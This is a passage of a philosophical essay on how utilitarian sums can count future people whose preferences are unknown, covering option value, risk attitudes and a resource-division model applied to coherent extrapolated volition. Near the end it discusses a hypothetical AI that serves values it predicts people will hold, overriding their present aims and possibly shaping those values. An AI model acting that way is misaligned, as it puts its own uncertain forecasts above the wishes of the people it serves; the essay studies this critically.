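Solow's method also relies on prices, which depend on tastes. Zwarthoed imagines future people who have lost the golden-cheeked warbler, a songbird, but have gained a vaccine against rhinopharyngitis, an inflammation of the nose and throat. Solow's accounts might record this as an even trade. Whether the trade is even for those people depends on how much they would have cared about the bird and how much they mind a sore throat. They cannot bid in today's markets, so today's prices do not reflect their tastes. If they want what we used up more than what we replaced it with, we will have left them less capacity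 than our accounts showed.

Solow makes an exception for unique things. He thinks it makes sense to preserve Yosemite or the Lincoln Memorial for its own sake, and imagines that nearly everyone would agree. But he has in mind people who are alive now. Someone in 2300 might have no interest in either place and get nothing from it, so the exception is based on our attachments and is little evidence of what future people will value.

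### Buried waste and mountain pastures

*Conflicting Views on a Neutrality Criterion for Radioactive Waste Management*, a chapter in the 1983 collection *Energy and the Future*, calls the disposal of radioactive waste a paradigm of an intergenerational moral problem. Some of the waste will stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Suppose a government can bury it cheaply at a shallow site or pay more for a deep one. The shallow site will start to leak in five thousand years and will then cause one extra fatal cancer a year for ten thousand years, or ten thousand deaths in total. We do not know what language the victims will speak or what they will worship, but the leak will matter to them unless they are indifferent to dying of cancer.

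A panel of the US National Academy of Public Administration, advising the Department of Energy, asked whether this generation's values will still apply in future generations (NAPA 1997). It found no commonly agreed principles that fully define how to take those generations' interests into account. We hardly need to answer the panel's question to choose between the two sites.

Ignorance still matters for some of the details. Later people may not understand our warning signs, or they may have a cure for the cancers. They might also want to dig the waste up and use it as fuel, which would favour a site they can reopen. Most of this uncertainty concerns what they will know and be able to do. Whether they want the fuel would depend partly on their tastes, but even people who want it will not want it to contaminate their wells.

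Suppose the government must decide what to do with a mountain district. It can pay the shepherds to stay, which will keep the pastures open and the local language alive, or it can let them leave and allow the forest to return. Either way, people in 2300 will have clean water, enough food and good hospitals. They may treasure the language. They may think grazing ruined the mountains and be glad of the forest, or they may care about neither and wish we had built ski runs. Knowing what human bodies need doesn't help the government choose.

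Barry would object to the ski runs. He thinks we should leave future people some mountains that nobody has mined or developed for profit, because access to unspoiled nature is an essential part of what matters, even for people who would be fully satisfied without it. He may be right, but a skier could fairly reply that Barry is now relying on his own idea of a good life, which he had called presumptuous.

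Zwarthoed tries to defend nature without relying on anyone's tastes. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, she argues that autonomous people need varied options so that they can exercise the physical, emotional, imaginative and intellectual capacities that humans have an innate drive to use. Variety matters because, if we only counted options, choosing whether to brush one's teeth before or after a shower would matter as much as choosing a career. She argues that contact with living things develops these capacities in a special way, so people may need it even if they don't miss it. If the psychology is right, the list of needs extends beyond health and safety. This argument gives us a good reason not to leave future people a world of plastic trees, but it does not settle the choice between pasture and forest, since both are full of living things.

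Asking which choices later people could undo helps somewhat. Gaba notes that if they can remove the buildings from a developed coast and restore it fairly quickly, they are as able as we are to act on their own values. The forest could return in some later century, but a language is hard to revive once children stop learning it, so a government that is unsure about later tastes has some reason to pay the shepherds. The strength of that reason depends on how likely anyone is to want the language and on how such chances should count in the sum. Partridge thinks ignorance calls for restraint, but he also says that to do nothing is to do something. The government cannot avoid the choice by leaving things alone, because without action the language will die.

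### Wishes about the world as a whole

Barry responds to disagreement about the good life by proposing that we leave future people conditions that can support a wide range of conceptions of it. This works fairly well for preferences about one's own life, since there can be shepherds in one valley and forest in the next, but badly for preferences about the world as a whole. If one group in 2300 wants every mountain to be wild and another wants sheep on every slope, a compromise that leaves room for both ways of life satisfies neither.

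The needs reply is least useful for preferences of this kind. Both groups need clean water, but we cannot infer from this which group will be larger or care more. Partridge observes that the causes of misery are much easier to identify than the sources of happiness, and that later people's satisfactions will come from cultural and technological changes we cannot imagine. He concludes that policy should put preventing harm before promoting good. This is sensible, but it relies on our knowing more about what would hurt future people than about what they will want.

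Golding was therefore too pessimistic about health and safety, which we can want for people however remote their ideals are from ours. A utilitarian can include these in the sum with some confidence. Later people's other preferences are much harder to include. A government could accept everything Partridge and Barry say about needs and pay for the deep burial site, but still not know what to do with the mountains.

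## How unknown preferences enter an expected sum

A utilitarian who does not know what someone will want can still give that person a term in the sum. As with a gamble, the term is the probability-weighted average of the utilities the person might assign to an outcome. A government choosing between pasture and forest for its mountains can therefore count people in 2300 by assigning probabilities to the preferences they might have, though the answer depends on where it gets those probabilities.

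### When opposite preferences cancel

Suppose the government has no idea whether people in 2300 will prefer pasture or forest, and considers each possible utility function as likely as its exact opposite. A 10 per cent chance that someone will prefer pasture by three units then offsets a 10 per cent chance that they will prefer forest by three. Opposites cancel, as they do when every possible utility function gets equal weight, so pasture and forest have the same expected utility for each person in 2300. Even eighty billion such people don't affect the comparison, so the preferences of people alive now decide it.

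The later people will still have definite preferences, and these may strongly favor one option overall. If each of the eighty billion independently had an even chance of preferring pasture or forest by one unit, the totals for the two options would typically differ by no more than a few hundred thousand units. But people who live at the same time share schools, stories and fashions. If they all came to want the same thing, with pasture and forest equally likely, the difference would be 80 billion units. The expected difference is zero in both cases, so a utilitarian who ranks options by their expected total treats them alike.

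The terms for later people don't cancel when we have evidence about what those people will prefer. We know, for example, that nearly all of them will prefer clean water to contaminated water. When there are many later people, even weak evidence about their preferences can decide the sum. Suppose each of the 8 billion people alive now prefers pasture to forest by one unit, and 80 billion later people will all share a one-unit preference for one or the other. The expected sum favours forest if the government thinks it more than 55 per cent likely that the later people will prefer forest. With the 10¹⁷ future lives in Thornley's example, a probability just above 50.000004 per cent would be enough. Nobody can estimate the preferences of people in the distant future that precisely, so a rounding error could decide the question.

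Perfect symmetry is also an assumption about what later people will want, because it implies that our preferences are no evidence of theirs. This is hard to believe about the next generation, who will learn many of their tastes from us, but more plausible about people a hundred thousand years from now. If we are choosing between fixed outcomes, including people whose preferences are unknown affects the comparison only through what we assume they prefer.

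### Letting later people choose

Often we can also leave a decision to the people it will affect. Suppose clearing a forest is worth 10 units to whoever clears it, and nobody can restore the forest afterwards. The standing forest will be worth 40 units to the next generation if they love forests and nothing if they don't, and the two are equally likely. Protecting it for good is therefore worth 20 on average. If the government keeps the forest and lets the next generation decide, forest lovers will keep it and get 40, while the others will clear it and get 10, for an average of 25. Economists call the extra 5 units over permanent protection an option value.

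Option value can change what we should do today. If the forest were worth only 16 units to people who love it, protecting it permanently would have an expected value of 8, less than the 10 from clearing it. Keeping it for now and letting the next generation choose would have an expected value of 13.

Option value also remains when unknown preferences are equally likely to go either way and so cancel in the expected sum. Suppose all eighty billion later people will prefer forest to cleared land by one unit each, or all will prefer cleared land by the same amount, with equal probability. If we count the utility of cleared land as zero, clearing the forest and protecting it permanently both have an expected value of zero for them. But if we keep the forest and let them choose, there is an even chance that they will gain a unit each, and if they don't want it they can clear it and lose nothing.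 The expected gain is 40 billion units, which is a strong reason to leave them the choice even though we have no reason to prefer either fixed outcome.

This assumes that later people make the choice together. If generations choose in turn, the first to dislike forests will clear the land for all later ones. If each generation had a 50% chance of disliking forests, the forest would have about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten generations.

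*Uncertain future preferences and conservation* (Chichilnisky, Beltratti and Heal, 1998) describes how earlier economists measured option value. Claude Henry defined it as the amount a person would pay to decide with full information instead of deciding everything at the start. In an example the paper cites, we know much more about the value of a rainforest's timber and farmland than about the value of the forest itself. The prospect of better research is then a reason to wait before clearing the forest, even though the research might find that the forest is worth less than we thought.

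### Two models of changing tastes

People use up most resources gradually, over many generations, so a planner also has to decide how fast to use them. Solow had argued that uncertainty about later tastes belongs at the centre of any account of sustainability, and Chichilnisky and colleagues built a model of it. Their planner divides a fixed stock of something like oil over time. Utility depends on consumption, with each extra unit adding less than the one before, and the planner discounts later utility at a constant rate. At some unknown date tastes change once and for all. With probability q, every level of consumption gives 1 + α times as much utility as before, and otherwise it gives 1 − β times as much. On average, utility changes by the factor

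Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β)

Suppose later people are equally likely to value oil 50 per cent more than we do or 50 per cent less. Then Γ is 1, and the best plan is the same as if tastes never changed. If the chance of the increase is 60 per cent, Γ is 1.1 and the planner should save more oil. The possibility that later people will value oil more is therefore a reason to save more of it only if we expect them to value it more on average.

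This model has no option value because learning people's tastes would not change what anyone does. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same number doesn't change which plan is best for them, so later people will use up whatever remains at the same pace whether they love oil or merely like it.

In a second version of the model, people also get utility from the stock that is left, as they might from a forest or a landscape. A change in tastes raises or lowers the utility of the remaining stock but not the utility of consumption. In this version, what later people want affects what they do, since people who love the forest will stop clearing it sooner. Chichilnisky and colleagues prove that the planner should always keep some of the stock while waiting to learn what later people want. This may be more or less than the planner would keep if tastes were certain never to change, and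 it is less when people are unlikely to come to love the forest more. They also conjecture that later people's freedom to consume a forest they don't value is itself a reason to conserve more now.

Both versions assume that the benefit of extra consumption doesn't depend on the state of the environment. Economists call such preferences separable. But a holiday abroad might matter more to someone whose local beach is filthy. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert (2004), in *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences*, drop the assumption and use the utility function

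U = (C·E^φ)^(1 − 1/σ) / (1 − 1/σ)

Here C is consumption and E is environmental quality. Consumption damages E, but E regenerates at a constant rate. The exponent φ measures how much people care about the environment relative to consumption, and σ measures how willing they are to move consumption from one time to another. When σ is below 1, extra consumption matters more in a worse environment. At some date φ will rise or fall, and the planner doesn't know which.

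If σ is exactly 1, utility becomes ln C + φ ln E, which is separable. The planner then conserves more whenever φ is higher on average after the change, much as in the earlier model. If σ is below 1, the answer also depends on the state of the economy. Suppose first that the planner knows the date of the change. In an impatient society with a poor environment, a high chance that people will come to care more about nature can be a reason to conserve more. In a patient society with a good environment, the planner has a reason to conserve more only if people are likely to care less. In between, the planner doesn't conserve more, whatever the probabilities. Even a planner with a reason to conserve more should hardly change course until the date is near.

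The result for a good environment follows from the formula, though it seems backwards. People who care a lot about nature and inherit plenty of it are already well off, so leaving them a little more can add less to their utility than it would for people who get less from the same environment. If the planner also doesn't know when tastes will change, the best plan may be to consume heavily before they do, as insurance against later hardship. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert suggest that this could explain the response of many rich countries to global warming.

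They concede that it is very hard to tell whether real preferences are separable. Their result also depends on how the planner compares people who care a lot about nature with people who care little. This comparison comes from using the same formula for both groups. But φ is an exponent, so if we measured environmental quality in different units and kept the formula, one group's utilities would change by a larger factor than the other's. This could change the recommended plan, even though the environment and everyone's tastes would stay the same.

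### How large a stranger's utilities are

The same problem arises whenever we add up the utilities of different people. Each person's unit of utility is arbitrary, so two functions can represent the same preferences even if one has numbers a thousand times as large. The choice of unit makes no difference when we consider one person alone, but it determines how much that person counts in a sum.

Suppose we know what some future group will want but not how strongly they will want it compared with us. We think it 99 per cent likely that their utilities run on the same scale as ours and 1 per cent likely that the scale is a thousand times as large. Each of them then has an expected weight of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11 times ours. The larger scale accounts for 10 of the 11. If a thousand of them disagreed with ten thousand of us by the same amount on each person's own scale, the expected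 sum would be higher if they got their way, almost entirely because of a possibility we think is only 1 per cent likely.

We could instead take their scale as the standard and work out our weight on it. There is a 99 per cent chance that one of our units is worth one of theirs, and a 1 per cent chance that it is worth a thousandth of theirs. Our expected weight is then about 0.99, so the two groups count almost equally and the ten thousand win easily. The probabilities are the same in both calculations. Before we can take an average, we need a common measure that doesn't depend on which group we started with.

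In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) explain why preferences alone don't obviously give us a way to compare well-being between people. If well-being consists of pleasure, we might compare people by the similarity of their brain states. If it consists of getting what one prefers, we have only a separate ranking for each person. Yet some comparisons seem plainly true. When someone gives $5 to provide a child with a mosquito net, the child can expect to gain far more than the donor loses.

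Harsanyi and others have tried to make such comparisons with extended preferences, preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. For example, Makena might prefer eating meat as herself to eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. If she can also rank gambles between such possibilities, her preferences put both lives on one scale. Greaves and Lederman think extended preferences make sense but are a poor basis for comparing well-being. Depending on how one develops the idea, it fails to respect people's preferences about their own lives, leaves a great many comparisons undecided, or requires odd commitments about how preferences relate to what is better. They also reject Harsanyi's claim that everyone ultimately has the same extended preferences. To use the method for people in the distant future, we would also need preferences about being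 someone whose wants we can't describe.

A simpler approach, called normalisation, is to choose a rule that puts everyone on the same scale. We could give each person's best outcome the number 1 and their worst outcome the number 0. The group with the possible thousandfold scale would then count like anyone else. But the rule ignores real differences in how much people care. If the only outcomes are pasture and forest, the preference of someone who is almost indifferent counts as much as that of someone who would be heartbroken to lose the pasture. Adding an outcome in which everyone gets cancer would shrink the numerical gap between pasture and forest for both people, though probably by different amounts. A government using this rule for people in 2300 would also have to guess their best and worst outcomes.

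Even with a common scale, the expected total may be infinite. Suppose a stranger's utility has a half chance of being 2, a quarter chance of being 4, an eighth chance of being 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum is infinite. In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) give two conditions under which maximising expected total utility makes sense. The expected number of people who will ever live must be finite, and each person's utility must have an upper and a lower limit.

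The condition on numbers is fairly easy to meet. If ten billion people live in each century and humanity has a 1 per cent chance of dying out after each one, the expected number of people is a trillion. But if the population doubled every century with the same risk, the expected number would be infinite. A sum that meets both conditions discounts later generations only for the chance of extinction, as Stern's rate does.

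A limit on utility keeps the sum finite, but it doesn't determine how much a stranger should count. With a limit of a thousand, the 1 per cent possibility would still dominate in the example above. Hammond and his co-authors avoid that problem by assuming that everyone has the same fundamental utility function, defined over complete descriptions of the consequences for a person. This puts everyone's utilities on a common scale, but only by assuming how a stranger's utilities compare with ours.

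### Caution on behalf of strangers

We also don't know how later people will feel about risk. In Harsanyi's theorem, a person's utilities already reflect any dislike of gambles, so this is not a separate problem. But many people break the rules the theorem assumes. People typically choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they typically prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to the amounts of money makes both choices maximise expected utility.

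The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory that allows such choices. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, it gives the value

worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) equals p, this is ordinary expected utility. Someone whose r(p) is p² cares more about avoiding the worse outcome, and values an even chance of 100 units or nothing at 25 units instead of 50.

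Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that climate policy should give more weight to its worse possible consequences, while still giving some weight to the better ones. Part of her case concerns choosing for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know. In one example, an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm completely but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice would leave some pain either way. As Mogensen (2022) explains in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely, because when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one. She extends this to decisions that mainly affect future people, since we know so little about their attitudes.

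Caution of this kind doesn't always favour conservation. Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. This weighting makes r(½) equal to one sixth. In the forest example, protecting the forest for good would then be worth less than 7 units, so clearing it for a certain 10 would be better. Keeping it and letting the next generation choose would still be the best option, worth 15, because they are sure of at least 10.

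Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, draws a more disturbing conclusion. In his model, humanity might have an extremely happy future lasting a billion years, an equally long and intense future of misery, a middling future, or an early extinction. He sets the probability of the happy future at one in a hundred thousand and the miserable one at one in ten million, so the happy future is a hundred times as likely. Reducing the risk of extinction therefore has enormous expected value. A donation that lowered the risk by one in a hundred thousand would add about a billion years of extremely happy life in expectation.

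Now suppose r(p) is p raised to the power 1.5. Pettigrew calls this moderate risk aversion. Under it, an even chance of 100 units or nothing is worth about 35 units. The weight on the happy future falls from 1,000 in a hundred million to about 3 in a hundred million, while the weight on the miserable future rises from 10 in a hundred million to about 15. Misery then outweighs happiness, so hastening extinction becomes better than preventing it. Pettigrew does not say we should act on this, and he notes that many readers will instead see it as a reason to reject the assumptions about value that produce it.

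Pettigrew thinks the conclusion might apply even to people who don't mind risk. In his example, a climber leading seven others on a rope must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Five of the eight would accept the risk of serious injury for a chance of reaching the summit, but three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and infers that when a choice could cause harm, we should combine the attitudes of everyone affected and give extra weight to the cautious ones. He does not go as far as Buchak, who would use the most cautious reasonable attitude. He thinks that if there were only a one in a million chance that someone would refuse a risk, they could hardly blame us for taking it on their behalf.

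Mogensen replies that Pettigrew's method doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok can each have 5 units of welfare, or we can toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. Both give a probability p of the better outcome a weight of p², so each values the coin toss at 2.75 and would rather have the 5. But the toss is certain to produce a total of 11 instead of 10. If we first add up the welfare in each outcome and then apply a shared attitude to risk, as Pettigrew does, we toss the coin against both their wishes. Pettigrew accepts this, since anyone who wants the largest total should toss it. Mogensen argues that we then can't justify the method as a way of respecting what people want.

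We could instead add up how much each person values each gamble. This respects Afryea and Beom-seok, but a utilitarian can't accept it, because it sometimes recommends an option that is certain to produce a smaller total. It also fails for people who may never exist. A gamble in which Afryea might not be born has no definite value for her, because she has no level of welfare in the outcomes where she doesn't exist. Counting only people who are certain to exist would leave out almost everyone in the distant future.

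Mogensen also tries valuing each possible population on the assumption that it exists, then applying the attitude to risk again across populations. In his example, two gambles are the same except that, in one of three equally likely states, one of them adds a person whose life is worth living. By this method, the gamble with the extra person is worth 4.55 units and the other 6.67, although the extra life makes nobody else worse off. He knows of no principle that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and still gives acceptable results when it varies.

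In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) add that our choices can affect which attitudes to risk people will have. Suppose a child you had in your turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. A different child, born in your stable thirties, would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. If you judge by the attitude of whichever child you have, you will conclude that you should have had the other one.

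They also doubt that a cautious person should want humanity to die out. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift probability from a miserable future to a good or middling one than to extinction. Working against permanent totalitarianism could do this directly. Since humanity is unlikely to end by voluntary agreement, trying to hasten extinction might mean encouraging wars or environmental disasters that make a miserable future more likely.

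These replies weaken the case for extreme caution on behalf of future people, especially for a utilitarian. Avoiding risks that people have not accepted makes sense as a way to respect each of them, but that respect can conflict with producing the largest total. A utilitarian can still be cautious about the far future because its worst outcomes would be very bad. That reason doesn't depend on guessing how much risk people in 2300 would accept.

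### Valuing positions instead of preferences

Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, avoid guessing what unborn people want. They imagine a planner who compares possible populations, such as ten billion people living in comfort and twenty billion who go hungry, before any of those people are conceived. Each person occupies a position, which might be an income, a state of health or a whole life story. The planner counts how many people are in each position and ranks the populations.

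They assume three things about the ranking. The planner can compare any two populations, and the comparisons are as consistent as the axioms require an individual's preferences to be. Adding the same group of people to both populations never changes which one is better. And if one group is better than another, then enough copies of the better group, compared with as many copies of the worse one, can make up for any other difference between two populations. From these assumptions they prove that the planner must rank populations by the sum

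I(p₁)u(p₁) + I(p₂)u(p₂) + …

where I(p) is the number of people in position p and u(p) is the value the planner gives to that position.

This avoids several of the problems with unknown preferences. All the values are on one scale, because the planner decides how many people in one position are worth as much as a given number in another. The zero isn't arbitrary either, because a position has zero value if adding someone in that position makes the population neither better nor worse. To handle uncertainty, the planner can include a possible state of the world in each position's description. The value of a position is then the value of its living conditions multiplied by the probability of that state. Opposite preferences don't cancel, because the planner never asks what people in 2300 will prefer.

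The assumption about making up for differences is the easiest to doubt. Rusonik and Gilboa point out that, under this assumption, if a monthly income of $1,100 is better than one of $1,000, giving enough people the extra $100 must outweigh the death of one person. They think the theorem may help people decide where adding up utilities is reasonable, and do not present it as an argument for utilitarianism.

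The planner assigns the values in this sum herself, without asking people how they see their own positions. She can include their tastes in the description of a position, but she must still decide how much those tastes matter. For example, if she assigns a lower value to a contented life among plastic trees than to an equally contented one among real trees, she is relying on her own view of nature, as anyone who applies a good-life measure does.

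## How counting many people with different values can lower the result

Suppose a planner knows what later people will want and can measure it on the same scale as what people want today. Including later people in the sum can still leave everyone now alive much worse off, because there are so many more later people. If she has instead misjudged what later people will want, including them can leave them worse off too.

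### Two groups and one stock of resources

A simple model illustrates both dangers. It has *n* present people, who share one set of aims, and *N* future people, who share another. The planner must commit a fixed stock of resources, which is land in the forest example and everything a very powerful AI could reach in the debate about CEV. She devotes a share *a* to present people's aims and the rest, 1 − *a*, to future people's aims.

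A person gets 1 unit of utility if the whole stock goes to their own group's aims, and *s* units if it all goes to the other group's. The number *s* is the overlap between the two sets of aims. If *s* is 1, the groups agree completely. If it is 0, neither group cares about the other's projects. Below 0, each would rather see the resources go unused than have the other group's projects go ahead. The utilities are therefore

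each present person: a + s(1 − a)

each future person: (1 − a) + sa

Multiplying by the number of people in each group and adding gives the total:

W = ns + N − (N − n)(1 − s)a

The share *a* appears only in the last term. If there are more future people than present people and *s* is below 1, any increase in *a* lowers the total. The planner therefore gets the highest total by setting *a* to 0 and spending everything on future people's aims. Each present person then gets *s* instead of the 1 they would get if the sum included only present people. They lose 0.1 units if the overlap *s* is 0.9, 1 unit if it is 0, and 1.5 units if it is −0.5.

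The numbers of people determine whose aims get the resources, and the overlap between aims determines how much everyone else loses. If everyone's preferences are equally strong, 8 billion and one future people would get everything against 8 billion present people, just as 80 billion would. A minority with stronger preferences could outweigh the majority, but this is harder when the majority is larger. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, writes that our descendants may well outnumber us by more than 100,000 to 1. At that ratio, our aims would get the resources only if we cared about the choice more than 100,000 times as much as each of them did.

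A minority's aims can occasionally win if its members care much more about the outcome. Suppose there are 99 future people for every present person. Each future person would get 1 unit from their own aims being served and 0.995 from ours, while each of us would get 1 unit from our aims and nothing from theirs. If our aims were served instead of theirs, the future people would together lose about half a unit for every present person, who would gain a whole unit, so the sum would favour our aims.

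A minority who disagree with us can also win if their preferences are strong enough. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss conscious computer programs that might have much stronger claims to resources than any human. If one of these minds cared a thousand times as much as a human about how the stock was spent, it would count as a thousand people. Slightly more than eight million of them could then outweigh everyone now alive.

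### How different later aims might be

The model's results depend heavily on the overlap. The overlap is probably close to 1 for clean water and safe food as long as people have bodies like ours. For other aims it may shrink over time, as Golding expected of ideas about the good life. If each century's aims overlap by 90 per cent with those of the century before, and the differences compound, the overlap with our aims would be about 35 per cent after ten centuries and about 4 per cent after thirty.

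In Thornley's billion-year future, only three in every million people live in the next thirty centuries. If people's aims drift steadily away from ours, those whose aims have least in common with ours would dominate the sum. Aims need not drift this steadily, since some may be rooted in human nature and others may come back into fashion. But a planner who relies on a high overlap between their aims and ours needs that overlap to last through the whole period she is counting.

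The overlap already includes present people's concern for their descendants. If I am pleased that people in 2300 will get what they want, I gain something when the planner serves their aims, and *s* is higher. One commenter on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* wanted an AI to count everyone else only through the commenter's own concern for them. In the model, this is best for the commenter, because a present person gets the most when *a* is 1, for any *s* below 1. Giving later people their own terms in the sum therefore takes more from present people than they would offer out of concern.

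A utilitarian will say that the same is true of adding anyone to a sum. People in rich countries care somewhat about people in poor ones, but a sum that counted the poor only as much as the rich care about them would be a bad guide to what is best overall. The commenter identifies who loses when future people are added, but a utilitarian needs a further reason to object to adding them.

### When extra resources matter less

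In the model so far, each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, so one group gets everything. Many people's preferences may work differently. Someone who wants to preserve ancient forests might care much more about saving the first tenth of them than the last tenth.

Suppose that there is no overlap, and that each person's utility is the logarithm of the share spent on their aims. The planner then maximises

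n ln a + N ln(1 − a)

A small increase in *a* raises present people's utility at the rate *n*/*a* and lowers future people's at the rate *N*/(1 − *a*). The total is highest when these rates are equal, at *a* = *n*/(*n* + *N*), so each group gets a share of the resources in proportion to its size. If there are 8 billion present people and 792 billion future people, present people's aims get 1 per cent of the resources. At Wilkinson's ratio, they get about a thousandth of 1 per cent.

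*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies a similar contrast in smaller decisions, such as how a public television station should divide its airtime between languages. Suppose 51 of 100 viewers speak one language, the other 49 speak another, and each viewer's utility is the share of airtime in their own language. The plain utilitarian rule gives the first language all the airtime, so it "ignores minority opinions entirely". Maximising the product of everyone's utilities, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms, divides the airtime 51 to 49. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (2024) also treats proportional shares as desirable when each voter supports only one project, such as a sports club.

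A station can adopt the product rule because it is fairer to minorities, but a utilitarian who adds utilities can use logarithms only if they describe what people actually want. Someone with logarithmic utility would be indifferent between a certain 10 per cent of the resources for their aims and an even chance of 1 per cent or 100 per cent. Some people might feel this way about forests, but someone who wants life on as many planets as possible might value the last planet as much as the first.

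Using logarithms also gives strange results when the groups' aims conflict. Suppose there are again 99 future people for every present person, the overlap is −0.5, and each person's utility is the logarithm of what they got in the original model. The logarithm falls without limit as that amount approaches zero, so the planner must keep everyone above zero, almost regardless of how much others lose. She spends about 34 per cent of the resources on present people's aims, mostly to offset the harm that future people's projects do them. Present people then get 0.005 of a unit each on the original scale, and future people get 0.495 instead of 1, so 99 per cent of the people lose about half of what they could have had for the sake of the other one per cent.

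### When later people also disagree with one another

Future people will probably not all share the same aims. Suppose the 792 billion belong to 99 cultures of 8 billion each, and no culture cares about any other's projects. Present people are then one of 100 equal groups. If each unit of resources is worth as much as the last, the sum is 8 billion units whichever group gets the resources. If one culture has slightly more people than the others, maximizing the sum gives it all the resources, although about 99 per cent of people wanted something else.

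A project that nobody wants very much could have an even higher total. If everyone in all hundred groups rates it at 0.02 of a unit, its total is 16 billion units, twice that of any one group's favourite project. Any project that everyone rates above 0.01 has a higher total than each of the favourites. With more groups of this size, an even weaker shared preference would be enough. Suppose the present generation would most like to fill a valley with orchards, and every later group has a similarly ambitious plan of its own. The sum might favour just mowing the grass, because everyone would like that a little.

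This counts as a good result under the sum because many people each get a little. Compromises between living people often turn out the same way. But each added culture makes it less likely that anyone would have chosen the outcome for themselves.

CEV acts only where people's extrapolated volitions agree, so adding people with different values would also lower the result by leaving less that everyone agrees on. Suppose each culture has a 90 per cent chance of accepting any given proposal, independently of the others. Ten cultures would all accept about one proposal in three, but fifty would all accept only about one in two hundred.

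Critics of CEV have pointed out that requiring less agreement brings its own danger. If almost everyone must agree, a small minority who think death is good for people could prevent the AI from extending anyone's life. But if a large majority is enough, 99 per cent of people might agree to kill the other 1 per cent. Counting future people makes the first problem worse because it adds possible objectors. It makes the second worse for present people in particular, because they could easily be the 1 per cent.

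### Serving aims that later people do not have

So far the planner has known what future people want. Now suppose she has to guess, and let *p* be the chance that the aims she serves are really theirs. A future person gets 1 unit if she guesses right and nothing if she guesses wrong. To keep things simple, suppose present people get *s* from the guessed aims in either case. Serving the guessed aims gives an expected total of *Np* + *ns*, while serving present people's aims gives *n* + *Ns*. The guess is therefore worth acting on only if

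N(p − s) > n(1 − s)

Suppose there are 99 future people for every present person and the overlap is 0.5. The planner believes 80 per cent of her guesses are right, but only 30 per cent are. The table shows the average results, with the totals divided by the number of present people.

| Aims the planner serves | Each present person | Each future person | Total per present person |
|---|---|---|---|
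| Present people's | 1 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| Future people's, always guessed right | 0.5 | 1 | 99.5 |
| Future people's, guessed right 80% of the time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 79.7 |
| Future people's, guessed right 30% of the time | 0.5 | 0.3 | 30.2 |

The planner expects a total of 79.7 but gets 30.2. Serving present people's aims would have produced 50.5. Compared with that outcome, each present person loses half a unit, and each future person loses a fifth of a unit because present people's aims would have suited future people better than the planner's guesses do.

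Being outnumbered and guessing badly therefore cause different kinds of loss. When the planner always guesses right, present people lose, but future people gain and the total rises from 50.5 to 99.5. When she is right 30 per cent of the time, both groups are worse off and the total falls, so she has made a mistake whichever group's values are better.

If future people greatly outnumber us, the right-hand side of the condition becomes negligible, and the planner should act on her guess only if *p* is greater than *s*. Present people's aims are already a rough guess about what later people want, and the overlap measures how accurate that guess is. The planner's forecast has to be more accurate than that. Adding more future people raises the stakes without improving her forecast.

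The forecast must be right more than 90 per cent of the time when the overlap is 0.9, but only slightly more than 1 per cent of the time when the overlap is 0 and there are 99 future people for each of us. In the second case, a planner who thought her forecast had a 2 per cent chance of being right would spend everything on it, despite a 98 per cent chance that nobody now or later would get anything they wanted. If the forecast's real chance of being right was half a per cent, the expected total would be about half of what she would have achieved by serving present people's aims.

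Critics of CEV have raised the same worry about an AI that foresees a change in people's values. The AI may satisfy people's present values less fully so that it can serve the ones it expects them to have later. One critic called this dangerous because the prediction may be wrong and because the AI's own actions will probably influence people's future values. The critic preferred an AI that follows present values, even in deciding how far to encourage or resist changes in them, but admitted that this has many drawbacks.

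A defender of CEV replied that people's extrapolated volitions would probably include not wanting later values forced on them while they still hold conflicting ones. This helps if the AI has extrapolated correctly, but an AI that is wrong about what people would want on reflection may make the same mistake about how quickly they would want it.

Another defender asked the critic to imagine stocking a spaceship with food for a thirty-year journey. The critic could choose the food without time to study nutrition, or have an expert choose it by analysing what the critic's body needs. The defender argued that we should use whichever method is more reliable, even if it isn't our own judgement. The critic accepted this for food, because what keeps a body healthy is fairly well defined, but not for values, where much depends on the person. In the model's terms, an expert's *p* can be high for nutrition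 and low for values. We can therefore put some trust in Partridge's list of what later people will need, but not in a forecast of their religion.

If the resources can be saved, the planner can let future people choose how to use them instead of guessing what they will want. This has the same effect as a perfect forecast. Present people still get only *s*, so it doesn't solve the problem of their being outnumbered.

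### Sentient non-humans and hostile aliens

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) that includes all present and future beings that can have good or bad experiences, including animals and possible digital minds.

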